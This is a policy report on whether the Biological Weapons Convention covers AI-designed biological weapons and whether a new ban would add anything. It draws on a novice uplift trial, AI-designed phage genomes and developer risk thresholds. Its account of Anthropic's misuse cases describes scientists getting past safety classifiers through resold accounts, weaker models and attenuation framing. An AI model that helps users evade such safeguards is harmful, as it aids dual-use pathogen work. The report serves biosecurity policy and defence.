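# Enforcing an international ban on AI-developed biological weapons, and how the EU AI Act treats such uses

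## What the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is a treaty in which 189 states have renounced biological weapons, meaning bacteria, viruses, toxins and other agents developed or kept to do harm. It opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975, decades before computer programs could propose new viruses. Now that they can, there is a question of whether the world needs an international ban on biological weapons made with the help of AI, and how anyone would enforce it.

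The Biological Weapons Convention already bans AI-developed biological weapons for every party to it, just as it bans weapons made with the microbiology of 1972. A weapon is AI-developed if an AI system materially helped with its design, production or planning. The ban is hard to enforce because the Convention has no inspectors and a state that breaks it faces no reliable penalty.

### The Geneva Protocol and its gap

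The Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbade the use in war of poison gas and of "bacteriological methods of warfare". The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, on its reference page *Biological Weapons Convention*, describes the 1972 treaty as a supplement to the Protocol, which had prohibited only use. A government could develop and store biological weapons without breaking the Protocol, and many kept offensive programmes on the theory that they would deter an enemy, as Borkar, Kumar and Connors (2025) recount in *Redefining Biological Weapons*. Several European countries developed such weapons in the 1930s and 1940s. Lele (2025), in *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention*, counts Japan's attacks on China as the only fully documented modern use by a state.

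Some governments also reserved the right to retaliate in kind when they joined the Protocol, so between those states it effectively banned only first use.

### What a party promises

The Convention moved the prohibition back to the development stage, so a state breaks the treaty when it starts to develop a weapon, even if it never fills a munition. ICRC's *Biological Weapons Convention* reproduces Article I, in which each party undertakes "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The undertaking also covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict.

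Article I's list of banned acts does not include "use". The parties addressed the omission at their review conferences, where they meet roughly every five years to review the treaty and try to agree on how to interpret it. At the seventh BWC Review Conference, in 2011, they reaffirmed that any use of biological agents for other than peaceful purposes is "effectively a violation of Article I", since nobody can use a weapon without first possessing it. They also declared that any remaining reservation to the Geneva Protocol that kept a right to retaliate with biological weapons was totally incompatible with the ban.

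Under Article III, a party may not transfer the forbidden items to anyone, or "in any way assist, encourage or induce" anyone to make or acquire them. The parties agreed in 2011 that this covers "any recipient whatsoever", from a foreign government down to a group inside one country, and they called for export controls to enforce it. They also agreed that a state should not use Article III as a pretext to restrict transfers of knowledge, technology and equipment for peaceful ends, which Article X obliges parties to facilitate. Both duties bear on an AI model that can help with vaccine research if it could also help someone make a weapon.

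Article IV requires each party to take the measures needed to prohibit and prevent biological weapons on its territory and anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. For AI this may be the most important of the three articles, because companies build most of the capable models and private individuals use them. A treaty between states binds these groups only through national law, so the 2011 conference called for penal legislation, for its extension to a state's own nationals abroad where the constitution allows, and for security rules in laboratories and during transport. It also repeated its call for action by parties that had still taken none of the necessary measures 36 years after the treaty entered into force.

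Membership is close to universal. Comoros became the 188th party in February 2025 and Kiribati followed as the 189th, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). All five permanent members of the UN Security Council belong, as does every member of the European Union. Take those two newcomers off the list of outsiders that the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* gave in 2024, and eight states remain:

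| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Signed but not ratified | Egypt, Haiti, Somalia, Syria |
| Neither signed nor ratified | Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea, Israel |

Of the eight states that are not parties to the convention, the absence of Israel, Egypt and Syria matters most for security, because they are in the same region and each has reason to watch the others. All eight still have some obligations under Security Council Resolution 1540, from 2004, which requires all states to keep biological, chemical and nuclear weapons out of the hands of non-state groups.

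### The general purpose criterion

Under Article I, whether a biological agent is forbidden depends on the purpose for which someone holds it and whether its type and quantity fit that purpose. The article has no list of forbidden germs. Lawyers and diplomats call this purpose-based test the general purpose criterion.

Under the Biological Weapons Convention, growing a pathogen can be lawful or forbidden depending on its purpose. A laboratory may grow the anthrax bacterium to make a vaccine for cattle, and the Convention encourages countries to share the know-how. If a military programme holds the same culture intending to load it into a weapon, the state running that programme is in breach. An inspector could not tell the two cultures apart under a microscope, and would have to look at other evidence, such as how much the laboratory grows compared with how much vaccine is needed, who pays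 for the work, and whether there is equipment nearby for spreading the product.

The example also illustrates dual use, meaning that the same knowledge, equipment or software can serve both peaceful and hostile purposes. This is true of almost everything in biology. A list of banned items would therefore either cripple medicine or leave large gaps, and it would go out of date with each new technique. The drafters avoided these problems by basing the ban on purpose, but a government can hide its plans or describe them as defence. Article I expressly permits "prophylactic" and "protective" work, and Borkar and colleagues point out that the tools for preparing a defence against a hypothetical AI-designed pathogen could also be used to create it.

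### Why the ban covers AI-designed agents

Article I applies to agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production". At the 2011 conference, the parties declared that the Convention unequivocally covers all "naturally or artificially created or altered" agents and toxins, and their components, whether they affect humans, animals or plants. A committee paper of the BWC Review Conference (2011) reproduces the same declaration from the 2006 conference.

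A virus whose genome an AI model proposed is an artificially created agent, and the model is part of the method used to produce it. Article I forbids such a virus if its purpose is hostile, but not if it is meant for a vaccine or a therapy, and the use of AI does not change this.

The parties have also moved towards covering software. Alan Duncan (2017), then a British foreign minister of state, told Parliament that the eighth review conference in 2016 had agreed that the prohibitions in Article I apply to scientific and technological developments without a peaceful purpose, in the life sciences and in other relevant fields of science. Computer science is an obvious candidate for a relevant field once software can design proteins.

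The parties have not agreed on a later statement. At the ninth review conference in 2022, a committee went through the treaty article by article but "was not able to reach consensus", according to the BWC Review Conference's *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022). The president then dropped that whole part of the outcome, according to CBW Events' *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023), one of a series of daily reports on the treaty's meetings. The parties' latest joint reading of Article I is thus ten years old and predates today's AI models. It still stands, and outside commentators read the treaty the same way. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* calls the use of AI "immaterial" to whether the Convention applies. *The INTENT Framework* (2025), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit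 that works on weapons of mass destruction, places AI-designed pathogens within the treaty's scope because its prohibitions depend on intent.

Borkar and colleagues want the parties to widen the convention's definition of a biological weapon to include "digital systems" and "computer code" that enable the production or use of harmful agents. They worry, among other things, that an attacker could hack a DNA synthesis company and make its machines produce the sequence for a toxin. The existing definition seems to cover that case, because it includes toxins whatever their method of production.

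Their proposal is stronger for a design that exists only as a file. A file is not a microbe, and it may not count as "equipment". The verb "develop" probably covers the design anyway, because a government that has its scientists design an agent on a computer for use in a weapon has begun to develop one. But the Convention does not define development, and Article I does not mention research, so a government could claim that it was still only doing research. How much that uncertainty matters depends on whether anyone could detect the work at that stage, which is a problem of enforcement.

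### What the Convention lacks

In a video message on 7 December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the parties' delegates in Geneva that the Convention has no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to assess scientific developments, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

Verification, in arms control, means gathering and judging evidence on whether a state is keeping to a treaty. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological Weapons Convention has no international organisation with its own inspectors to do this, and attempts to add a verification system have failed. Its parties are supposed to exchange annual declarations, called confidence-building measures, about their laboratories, disease outbreaks and related matters. A party that suspects another of violating the treaty can ask for consultations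 or complain to the Security Council.

The convention's closest equivalent to a secretariat is the Implementation Support Unit, which the parties created in 2006 and fund themselves. It is part of the Geneva branch of the UN disarmament office. The unit organises meetings, collects the yearly declarations and encourages more states to join, but it has no mandate to carry out investigations. In 2022 the parties decided to enlarge it from three staff members to four.

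The convention still lacks a scientific body, which it needs because a test based on purpose requires people who can judge what a new technique is good for. In 2022 the parties decided to "develop with a view to establishing" a mechanism that would review new science and advise them. They left the details to a working group that decides by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) sets out both the 2022 decision and the consensus rule. Four years later the mechanism still does not exist. The group's chair opened its August 2026 session by citing the use of AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature, as CBW Events reported. Delegates made progress on the mechanism that month, for instance on how often it would report, but remained deeply divided over controls on transfers, according to the Nuclear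 Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). That left five days of negotiation, in December, to finish a report for the next review conference in 2027.

### Two kinds of model, and a different kind of law

"AI" in this debate refers to two different technologies. A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can competently perform a wide range of tasks. In biology, as in other fields, it can explain a published paper, plan a project or help someone work out why an experiment failed. A biological design tool is a narrower model, trained on biological data such as protein or genome sequences, that predicts or proposes new sequences. Its users are usually scientists, who need to know what to ask for and what to do with the answer.

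An article from the Finnish think tank Centrum Balticum links design tools to the fear of new types of weapon, and language models to the fear that more people will learn to work with dangerous pathogens that already exist. The two overlap, because a general-purpose model can also operate a design tool for its user. The distinction does not affect legality under the Convention, but it does affect which duty is at issue. A government that uses a design tool to make a new weapon breaches Article I itself. If a chatbot helps a private citizen towards an existing weapon, the question is whether the government has done enough under Article IV.

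Article IV lets each state choose how to implement the Convention, and laws on AI are one option. The European Union's AI Act, a law on products and models that entered into force in 2024, places duties on companies that supply AI systems and general-purpose models in the EU, and on organisations that use such systems. It regulates how companies build and sell models, and is not an arms-control measure like the Convention, which governs what states may do with organisms.

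## What AI adds to the making of biological weapons

AI helps most with the parts of a weapon project that people do at a desk, such as reading the science, planning experiments and analysing data. It helps less with laboratory work, and there is almost no public evidence on whether it helps anyone produce an agent in quantity or deliver it. The benefit also depends on the user, because a virologist with a laboratory can act on advice that a beginner could not check.

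### The stages of a weapon project

Anyone who wants a biological weapon has to get through six stages, and failure at any of them ends the project.

| Stage | What it involves | Help from AI so far |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Deciding to have a weapon | None needed |
| Knowledge | Learning the biology and planning the work | Large, especially for people who can judge the answers |
| Design | Choosing an existing agent or devising a new one | Real for single proteins, limited for viruses |
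| Acquisition | Getting the organism, materials and equipment | Mostly paperwork and searching |
| Production | Making the agent and keeping it usable | Modest in the one large trial, which covered only small-scale laboratory work |
| Delivery | Getting the agent to its victims | No public test |

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much more a person can do towards a task with AI than with other available help. The comparison matters because search engines, textbooks and videos already teach a great deal of biology. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, most of these developers treat a model as dangerous once it meaningfully reduces the expertise, resources or time that a low-skilled person would need to create a biological threat. There is no agreed figure for how large a reduction must be to count as meaningful.

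The cheapest way to test for uplift is to give a model a written exam. The best models already outperform experts on written questions about laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. But an exam can't measure whether a beginner would know what to ask, notice a wrong answer or have the manual skill to do the work, which has to be tested with beginners in a laboratory.

### A trial with 153 beginners

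*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study from the summer of 2025 that recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory and attempt five tasks that together model making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that scientists use to carry genes into cells.

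The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their usual safety classifiers (programs that screen requests and block dangerous ones). Both groups received safety training and a short course in using AI, but no instruction in laboratory technique. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had submitted them.

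The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

The AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, but even that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues then combined the tasks in one statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have slightly reduced people's chances of success or more than doubled them. The AI group also got further through the procedures,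 with more people reaching 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

The chat logs and surveys suggest some reasons why the exam results did not carry over. Models often gave wrong sequences and wrong materials for the DNA task, and beginners would have struggled to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Heavy users of AI did no better at growing cells than light users. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it grew more convinced it would have helped.

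The trial had low statistical power because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The result therefore makes a dramatic effect unlikely but does not rule out a moderate one. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did each task separately, so even the nine who finished did not show that they could have made a virus on their own.

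The models' age is a bigger problem for anyone using the result today. Participants worked with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, among others, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their numbers as a worst-case estimate of what the best models can do.

### What developers report about newer models

Expert opinion has changed considerably in two years. In August 2024, according to Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024), specialists at OpenAI and the research institute RAND, among others, held that the language models of the time did not raise the risk of someone creating a bioweapon. The following year Anthropic put stronger protections on Opus 4, then its most advanced model, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make such a weapon.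 Opus 4 was one of the models in the trial, so Anthropic probably added the protections before the model posed that danger.

Anthropic now uses two capability thresholds. A model reaches "CB-1" if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and "CB-2" if it could replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter safeguards on Fable. Anthropic placed the model above CB-1 and below CB-2, a judgement it held "with some uncertainty". In June, it had concluded that the earlier Mythos 5, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

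Version 5.2 followed on 9 November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on its system card, cites an exercise in which people used the model on a demanding research problem. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions unaided would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with Opus 5.5, a less capable model. But no submission had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic described "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as treating a small variation on existing work as a new idea.

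Mowshowitz agrees that the model is below the CB-2 threshold but asks what score would have put it above. The question is fair because Anthropic writes the threshold, runs the tests and decides the result. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company also revised its threshold for novel weapons during the year. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside critique of the assessment of Mythos 5.1, calls for larger tests with human participants and for independent assessments.

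On OpenAI's own scale, a "High" rating means roughly that a model could help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. TokenFeed's *OpenAI's fastest model is now a biosecurity concern* reports that GPT-5.5 Instant was the first of the company's fast models to get that rating, which suggests that the capability is no longer confined to the slowest and most expensive products. Google has tracked the same danger since 2024, and its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information among four areas where future models seem most likely to pose severe risks.

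If these ratings are right, today's models could help a beginner more than the trial's models did. But the ratings are forecasts based on tests, and the trial showed that test scores can overstate what a beginner will manage to do in the lab.

### AI-designed viruses

Biological design tools raise a separate worry, that people could use them to create new agents. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, a March 2025 report by a committee of the US National Academies, examined three tasks: designing single molecules such as toxins, modifying an existing pathogen to make it more virulent, and designing a virus from scratch.

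The committee found that design tools could already do useful work on single molecules. The summary of *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* describes the tools as limited in their ability to predict how a virus causes disease and how it spreads. A designer would need both predictions to create an epidemic agent or modify an existing one. One cause of this limitation was a shortage of data for models to learn from. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026) recounts that the committee found few high-quality datasets outside areas such as protein sequences and structures.

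Six months later a team in California showed that AI could design an entire working viral genome. King, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, designed bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect only bacteria. A genome language model learns from DNA sequences much as a chatbot's model learns from text, and it can then write new ones. The team used a small, well-studied phage as the template. They built and tested about 300 of the designs, and 16 were working viruses.

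*PhageBench* (2026), a later test of language models on phage genomes, dates the preprint to September 2025. The result was therefore eleven months old when the chair of the Biological Weapons Convention's working group raised the subject of AI-designed viruses in August 2026.

The phage work makes part of the National Academies' findings out of date, since AI-written viral genomes can now work. But the committee's main point still holds. The team started from a known virus, and 19 in 20 of its designs failed. It could find the ones that worked because a phage can be tested quickly and safely on a dish of bacteria. No such test exists for how a new virus would behave in people, and the phage work did not supply the missing data on human disease and spread.

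The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) found that, a year after the preprint, no published study had shown AI designing a new human pathogen that then worked in experiments. It also describes a narrowing gap between design and physical testing, because some laboratories now link design software to automated equipment that builds and tests each proposal and returns the results to the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that AI agents, meaning language models that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, may substantially lower the expertise needed to use the design tools.

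### Five cases from Anthropic

All of this evidence concerns what people could do, and there is much less evidence of what they actually try to do. On 10 September 2026, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which describes five cases of scientists using Claude for work that could support biological weapons development. To the company's knowledge, no private firm had disclosed anything of the kind before. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries.

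The best-documented case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application about chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe pain and fever for weeks or months. The application proposed gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger property, and the changes could have made the virus more dangerous. The applicants seemed to be civilians but planned to work at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the requests to an unauthorised platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where it does not offer Claude. It banned the accounts, helped to take down the network behind them, and informed government authorities and other AI companies. The operator returned within days and used more permissive models for the biology requests that Claude would refuse. The research continued, and Claude later helped edit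 the written results.

Over several weeks and thousands of messages, another researcher used Claude to plan experiments on how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals. About half of the confirmed human cases of such viruses have been fatal, though the viruses do not yet spread efficiently between people. Classifiers on the stronger Claude models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher used two of the weakest models. Anthropic judged that these models gave limited and mainly clerical help. It was more concerned by signs that the research group probably had the virus in its laboratory.

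In the third case, an account resold access to more than a dozen customers. One customer had Claude Opus 5 write an entire grant application in about an hour, for research at a state-associated laboratory on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having CB-1 capability. The classifier allowed the work because its stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

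The last two cases involved toxins, which do not spread from person to person. One researcher compiled a catalogue of venom molecules and built a system to generate improved versions, with the stated goal of developing new painkillers and other medicines. Some of the molecules acted on targets linked to paralysis. The other researcher redesigned toxins by computer for a national research programme and wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude, telling it to keep the identities of the bacterial toxin and viral proteins vague. The researcher may have had something to hide or may only have been guarding the work from competitors, as scientists ordinarily do.

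Anthropic could not tell which of this work was hostile, and it does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. Each project had a plausible medical or defensive purpose, but an experienced weapons scientist would make sure to have one. The scientists themselves might not know what their work was for. Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Under the Convention's general purpose criterion, whether an agent is prohibited depends on why someone holds it, and the company had only the text of conversations to judge that from.

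In both toxin cases, Anthropic could establish where the users were and banned their accounts for breaking its rule on supported countries, without having to decide what the research was for. A user's location is easier to prove than hostile intent, but the rule would not stop the same project in a country where Claude is sold.

Claude did substantial work in the orthopoxvirus and toxin cases and some in the bird flu case. Anthropic says this happened because it built the classifier to keep known catastrophic weapons from novices, and these users were experts working on something else. *Anthropic report*, a physician's commentary (Gounder, 2026), gives the safeguards too much credit when it describes the company as having voluntarily blocked five concerning chats.

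Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it considers adversarial and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It presents the cases as evidence that state-linked scientists want American models for dual-use research and evade controls to get them, but it does not claim that an attack is near. Outsiders cannot check the details while the names stay secret. Anthropic also draws a commercial conclusion, that companies should offer advanced biology only to vetted customers, as it already does with Mythos. But it reports several failures of its own controls, which makes its account more believable.

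### Are production and delivery still the hard part?

Sceptics argue that the obstacle to making biological weapons has always been the practical work rather than a lack of information. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* notes that people would have to synthesise an AI-generated design and test it before they knew whether it was of any use. They would then have to produce and deliver the weapon, and even well-resourced groups have failed at these stages. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, premises and trained scientists in the early 1990s, but its attempts to attack people with anthrax and botulinum toxin caused no known deaths.

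For beginners, the trial supports the sceptics. About 94% of participants failed to complete the core tasks, even with a working laboratory, free materials and unlimited attempts. But some practical skills may be a weaker barrier than experts assume. Growing cells is supposed to be a craft that people learn from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it with no mentor and no AI.

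The physical side of a weapons project also involves desk work. In one conventional-weapons case in Anthropic's September report, a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find intermediaries for European-made goods that the bureau could not buy directly because of export controls. In another, a group in Yemen test-fired a guided rocket whose software it had developed with Claude. The test seems to have failed, and within hours the group was asking Claude why. Neither case involved biology, but they suggest that AI can speed up buying and troubleshooting in a weapons project, even though the hardware can still fail.

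There is no experiment on delivery, and nobody should run one. None of Anthropic's five biological cases, as the company describes them, reached that stage. The sceptical argument is strong for a lone beginner with a chatbot, but much weaker for a government, which can hire people with the practical skills and give them a laboratory, and may have had both for years.

### Novices and state programmes

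On present evidence, trained scientists with laboratories gain more from AI than novices do. They ask better questions and can recognise a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues suggest this as one reason the beginners in their study gained so little, while AI has sped up the work of trained researchers elsewhere. The users in Anthropic's cases were working scientists, several with state support. The company's clearest warning about uplift in 2026, in the Mythos 5 card, concerned well-resourced actors.

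The actors that gain the most capability from AI do not necessarily add the most risk. A state programme could reach most of its goals without AI, which mainly saves it time, at least until a model passes something like the CB-2 threshold. A novice starts with almost no chance of success, so even a large multiple of that chance may still be small. But there are far more potential novices than state programmes, and they may be harder to deter. If newer models have raised novices' odds well beyond what the 2025 trial measured, novices could become the greater worry, but finding out would require another trial.

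Novices and state programmes call for different enforcement. A novice depends on other people's services, so an AI company can refuse to answer and a DNA supplier can refuse to sell. The police can also make an arrest. A state programme can do without most of those services. One of the military researchers in Anthropic's conventional weapons cases was already running a separate AI model on an internal network, where no outside company could monitor or ban anyone. The police in such a country work for the government that wants the weapon, so enforcement falls to other states, which would first have to find out that the programme exists.

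## Whether a separate ban on AI-developed weapons would add anything

A treaty banning only AI-developed biological weapons would add almost nothing, because the Convention already bans them. An agreement about AI models could add more, for instance by settling which models a company may publish. But governments have not agreed on how to tell a dangerous model from a safe one, and public accounts of their AI talks in autumn 2026 do not mention biological weapons.

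### The case for naming AI

The Convention does not define what Article IV's duty of prevention means for an AI company. An explicit ban would specify the conduct that legislators have to outlaw.

A separate ban could also apply earlier than Article I, which takes effect once someone starts to develop a weapon. A company that trains, publishes or sells access to a model capable of helping with one has not reached that point, and its own purpose is usually commercial or medical. Yet a government can still intervene easily at this stage, because nobody can recall a model that strangers have copied.

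A treaty would also oblige every party to pass similar laws for its companies. One country's strict law would achieve little if companies elsewhere kept answering the same requests, because users can change suppliers, as the operator in Anthropic's chikungunya case did.

Campaigners for a separate ban usually call for "red lines", limits that no developer may cross. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which Nobel laureates and AI researchers signed in September 2025, asked governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026 and listed engineered pandemics among the dangers. That deadline is about to pass without an agreement.

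Specialists asked for something narrower at a meeting that the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and RAND co-chaired during the 2025 AI summit in Paris. According to NTI, they wanted technical experts to agree on which AI capabilities pose unacceptable biological risks, and then to win political support for limits on them. These limits would apply to what a model can do, whatever its developer intends. Article I of the Convention instead restricts biological agents according to their purpose, so a limit on AI capabilities would be a new kind of rule.

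### Is the existing definition enough?

The Nuclear Threat Initiative published two papers in November 2025 that reached opposite conclusions about the Convention's definition of a biological weapon. INTENT, by Clement Bijl, Yasmin Cürük and Nina Ding, argues that the definition should stay as it is because it already covers new techniques. In their view, the treaty is weak because hostile purpose is hard to prove, and a new definition would not change that.

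They admit that the broad wording leaves room for disputes. In 1996 Cuba accused the United States of dropping a crop pest from an aircraft, and the parties then disagreed about whether insects could be biological weapons. Denmark and the Netherlands said that the Convention did not cover them. In 2022 Russia told the Security Council that it had found American-backed weapons programmes in Ukraine, a claim other governments rejected as disinformation. A clearer definition might have settled the argument about insects, but it would not have resolved the Russian allegation, because that dispute was over facts.

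Bijl, Cürük and Ding want to judge laboratories by what outsiders can observe instead of redefining weapons. Assessors would rate each facility from 1 (low risk) to 4 (high risk) on four indicators: the agents it holds and how well it contains them, the quality of its leadership's oversight, its safety paperwork and vetting, and its openness to outside review. An average in the highest-risk tier could justify an international investigation without anyone having to accuse the host government of making weapons.

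Averaging the scores is a weakness because good scores can offset a bad one. A laboratory that held dangerous agents for no good reason but had excellent committees, paperwork and public relations would score 4, 1, 1 and 1, an average of 1.75. A state hiding a weapon programme would take care over its paperwork. The scheme also assesses places where people handle organisms, and a team that only designs agents on a computer might have no such place to visit.

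Borkar and colleagues argue that the definition is becoming outdated. Besides computer code, they would add microbes that attack materials, such as bacteria that corrode pipelines or concrete, and cyberattacks that cut people off from essential biological products. They cite the 2017 NotPetya attack, which halted vaccine production at the drug company Merck for months. They would have the parties affirm the wider interpretation at a review conference or a special meeting, which is simpler than negotiating a new treaty.

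The proposal on materials may fill a real gap, since the parties' 2011 declaration refers to agents that affect humans, animals and plants. The proposal on essential products goes too far, because a ransomware attack on a vaccine factory could count as a biological weapon even if nobody had made or released an organism. The new wording would cover digital systems and code only if someone designed them "for hostile purposes", so an accuser would still face the problem of proving intent.

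Banning a list of AI techniques would also be unwise, because the list would go out of date as quickly as a list of germs, and a government could claim that any technique not on it was allowed. Under a ban limited to AI-developed weapons, an accuser would have the extra burden of proving that AI had materially helped, and the suspect state could answer that its scientists had worked without it. Worse, a separate ban might suggest that the Convention had not already covered such weapons, although a sentence reaffirming the existing rule would prevent that.

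Lists can still be useful if the ban does not depend on them. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals by purpose, and it also lists particular chemicals that states must declare and inspectors may check. After the 2018 Novichok nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, the convention's parties did not add that family of chemicals to the lists until late 2019, but using Novichok as a weapon was already illegal under the purpose test. A future agreement on AI could copy this arrangement, with Article I as the ban and a list of model types that developers have to report or test.

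### Publishing a model

If a company publishes the weights of a capable biological design tool, the publication probably breaches neither Article III nor Article IV of the Convention as currently worded, as long as the model has real peaceful uses. Weights are the numbers a model has learned in training. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers, where its maker can't see what they do or cut off their access.

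The items that Article III forbids a party to transfer do not include model weights. The article also forbids assisting in making a weapon, and a published model could certainly assist. But Article III does not specify whether a state has to know whom it is assisting. Under the general law of state responsibility, as the UN's International Law Commission set it out in 2001, a state that aids another state's wrongdoing is responsible only if it knows the circumstances. By that standard, a government laboratory would be in breach if it sent a model to a ministry it knew was running a weapons programme, but probably not if it put the same model on a public website.

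Article III binds states, but most publishers are companies or universities, so the question is whether their governments have done enough under Article IV. One example is Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* reports that a risk evaluation found the model refuses requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models do. That is a difference of degree, and Article IV does not set a standard for how often a model must refuse. China could also point to its duties under Article X.

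Governments can already control publication. In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to obtain an export licence before publishing a study of bird flu in an American journal, reasoning that sending out sensitive knowledge was a form of export. It granted the licence and the paper appeared. The same reasoning could apply to model weights. But Dutch licensing rules do not bind developers in other countries, and a model released openly in one permissive country can be downloaded elsewhere. A shared rule on releasing models is therefore the strongest candidate for a new agreement.

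### A design that nobody builds

The wording of Article I supports the view that designing an agent on a computer for hostile purposes already counts as development. The article lists "develop" and "produce" as separate acts, and "develop" would be redundant if development began only when someone made the agent. A defence ministry could therefore be in breach even if it cancelled the project before any laboratory work began.

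The purpose of a design matters more than whether an organism exists. A defence laboratory might design the same agent to test whether its vaccines would work, and a company's safety team might ask a model for designs to see whether it refuses. Both would say their work was protective. Anthropic faced the same doubt about purpose with the researcher who redesigned toxins by computer.

A clause could state that "develop" includes design on a computer for hostile use. It would change little between governments, since a file is easy to hide and an inspector would have nothing to sample. It could matter more in a criminal court, where judges tend to read offences narrowly and a defendant could argue that a file is not a biological agent. But a national parliament can amend its own criminal law to cover such design without waiting for a treaty.

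### James Lewis's argument that it is too early

James Lewis, a technology fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), thinks calls for an international agreement are premature. He based his argument on the history of arms control and made it before the United States and China opened their AI dialogue in September 2026.

In Lewis's account, rivals reach agreements when they fear the same thing. The Cuban Missile Crisis led to a generation of treaties because leaders on both sides remembered the Second World War and feared another. Rivals must also agree that the danger calls for joint action, and Lewis saw little sign of that from Russia or China. They also need to limit the number of negotiators, because each additional participant makes a deal harder. He would not start at the United Nations or give company executives equal standing with states. Any agreement would need the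 personal backing of the leaders of the major nuclear powers and would be worth little without China.

An agreement that met these conditions could take either of two forms. One is a political pledge by the presidents of the United States, China and Russia not to use AI in research on advanced biological weapons. Lewis thought this unlikely because China and Russia were preoccupied and the Trump administration preferred to talk about trade. The other is a set of performance thresholds like those in the Missile Technology Control Regime, under which supplier countries restrict missile exports by range and payload. Lewis says nobody yet understands AI well enough to write thresholds that would last.

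His argument about thresholds is well supported. Engineers can measure how far a missile flies, but how much a model helps depends on who is using it, and exam scores can overstate that help, as the trial with beginners showed. AI companies each set their own thresholds. A common threshold would also affect countries unequally. Lewis recalls that in talks on conventional arms, China proposed limits that covered American weapons but not its own. A limit on the most capable models would currently affect mainly American companies, so the US government would have reason to suspect the same tactic.

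All three countries already made this pledge when they joined the Convention. Article I applies whether or not AI is used, so a new promise about AI would add political attention but no new duty. It might still be worth having if it led officials to agree on what evidence would show a breach.

Lewis is less convincing on the weapons themselves. He calls them easy to make but hard to use, since a pathogen can infect the side that releases it, and he does not expect AI to change this. The trial suggests that they are hard to make, at least for beginners. Borkar and colleagues fear that AI and synthetic biology will let designers control an agent's effects, which would make such weapons more attractive. This is speculative as long as design tools cannot reliably predict how a virus will spread. But if the tools improve, one of the main deterrents to using these weapons would weaken, and a government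 that waited for proof might start negotiating too late.

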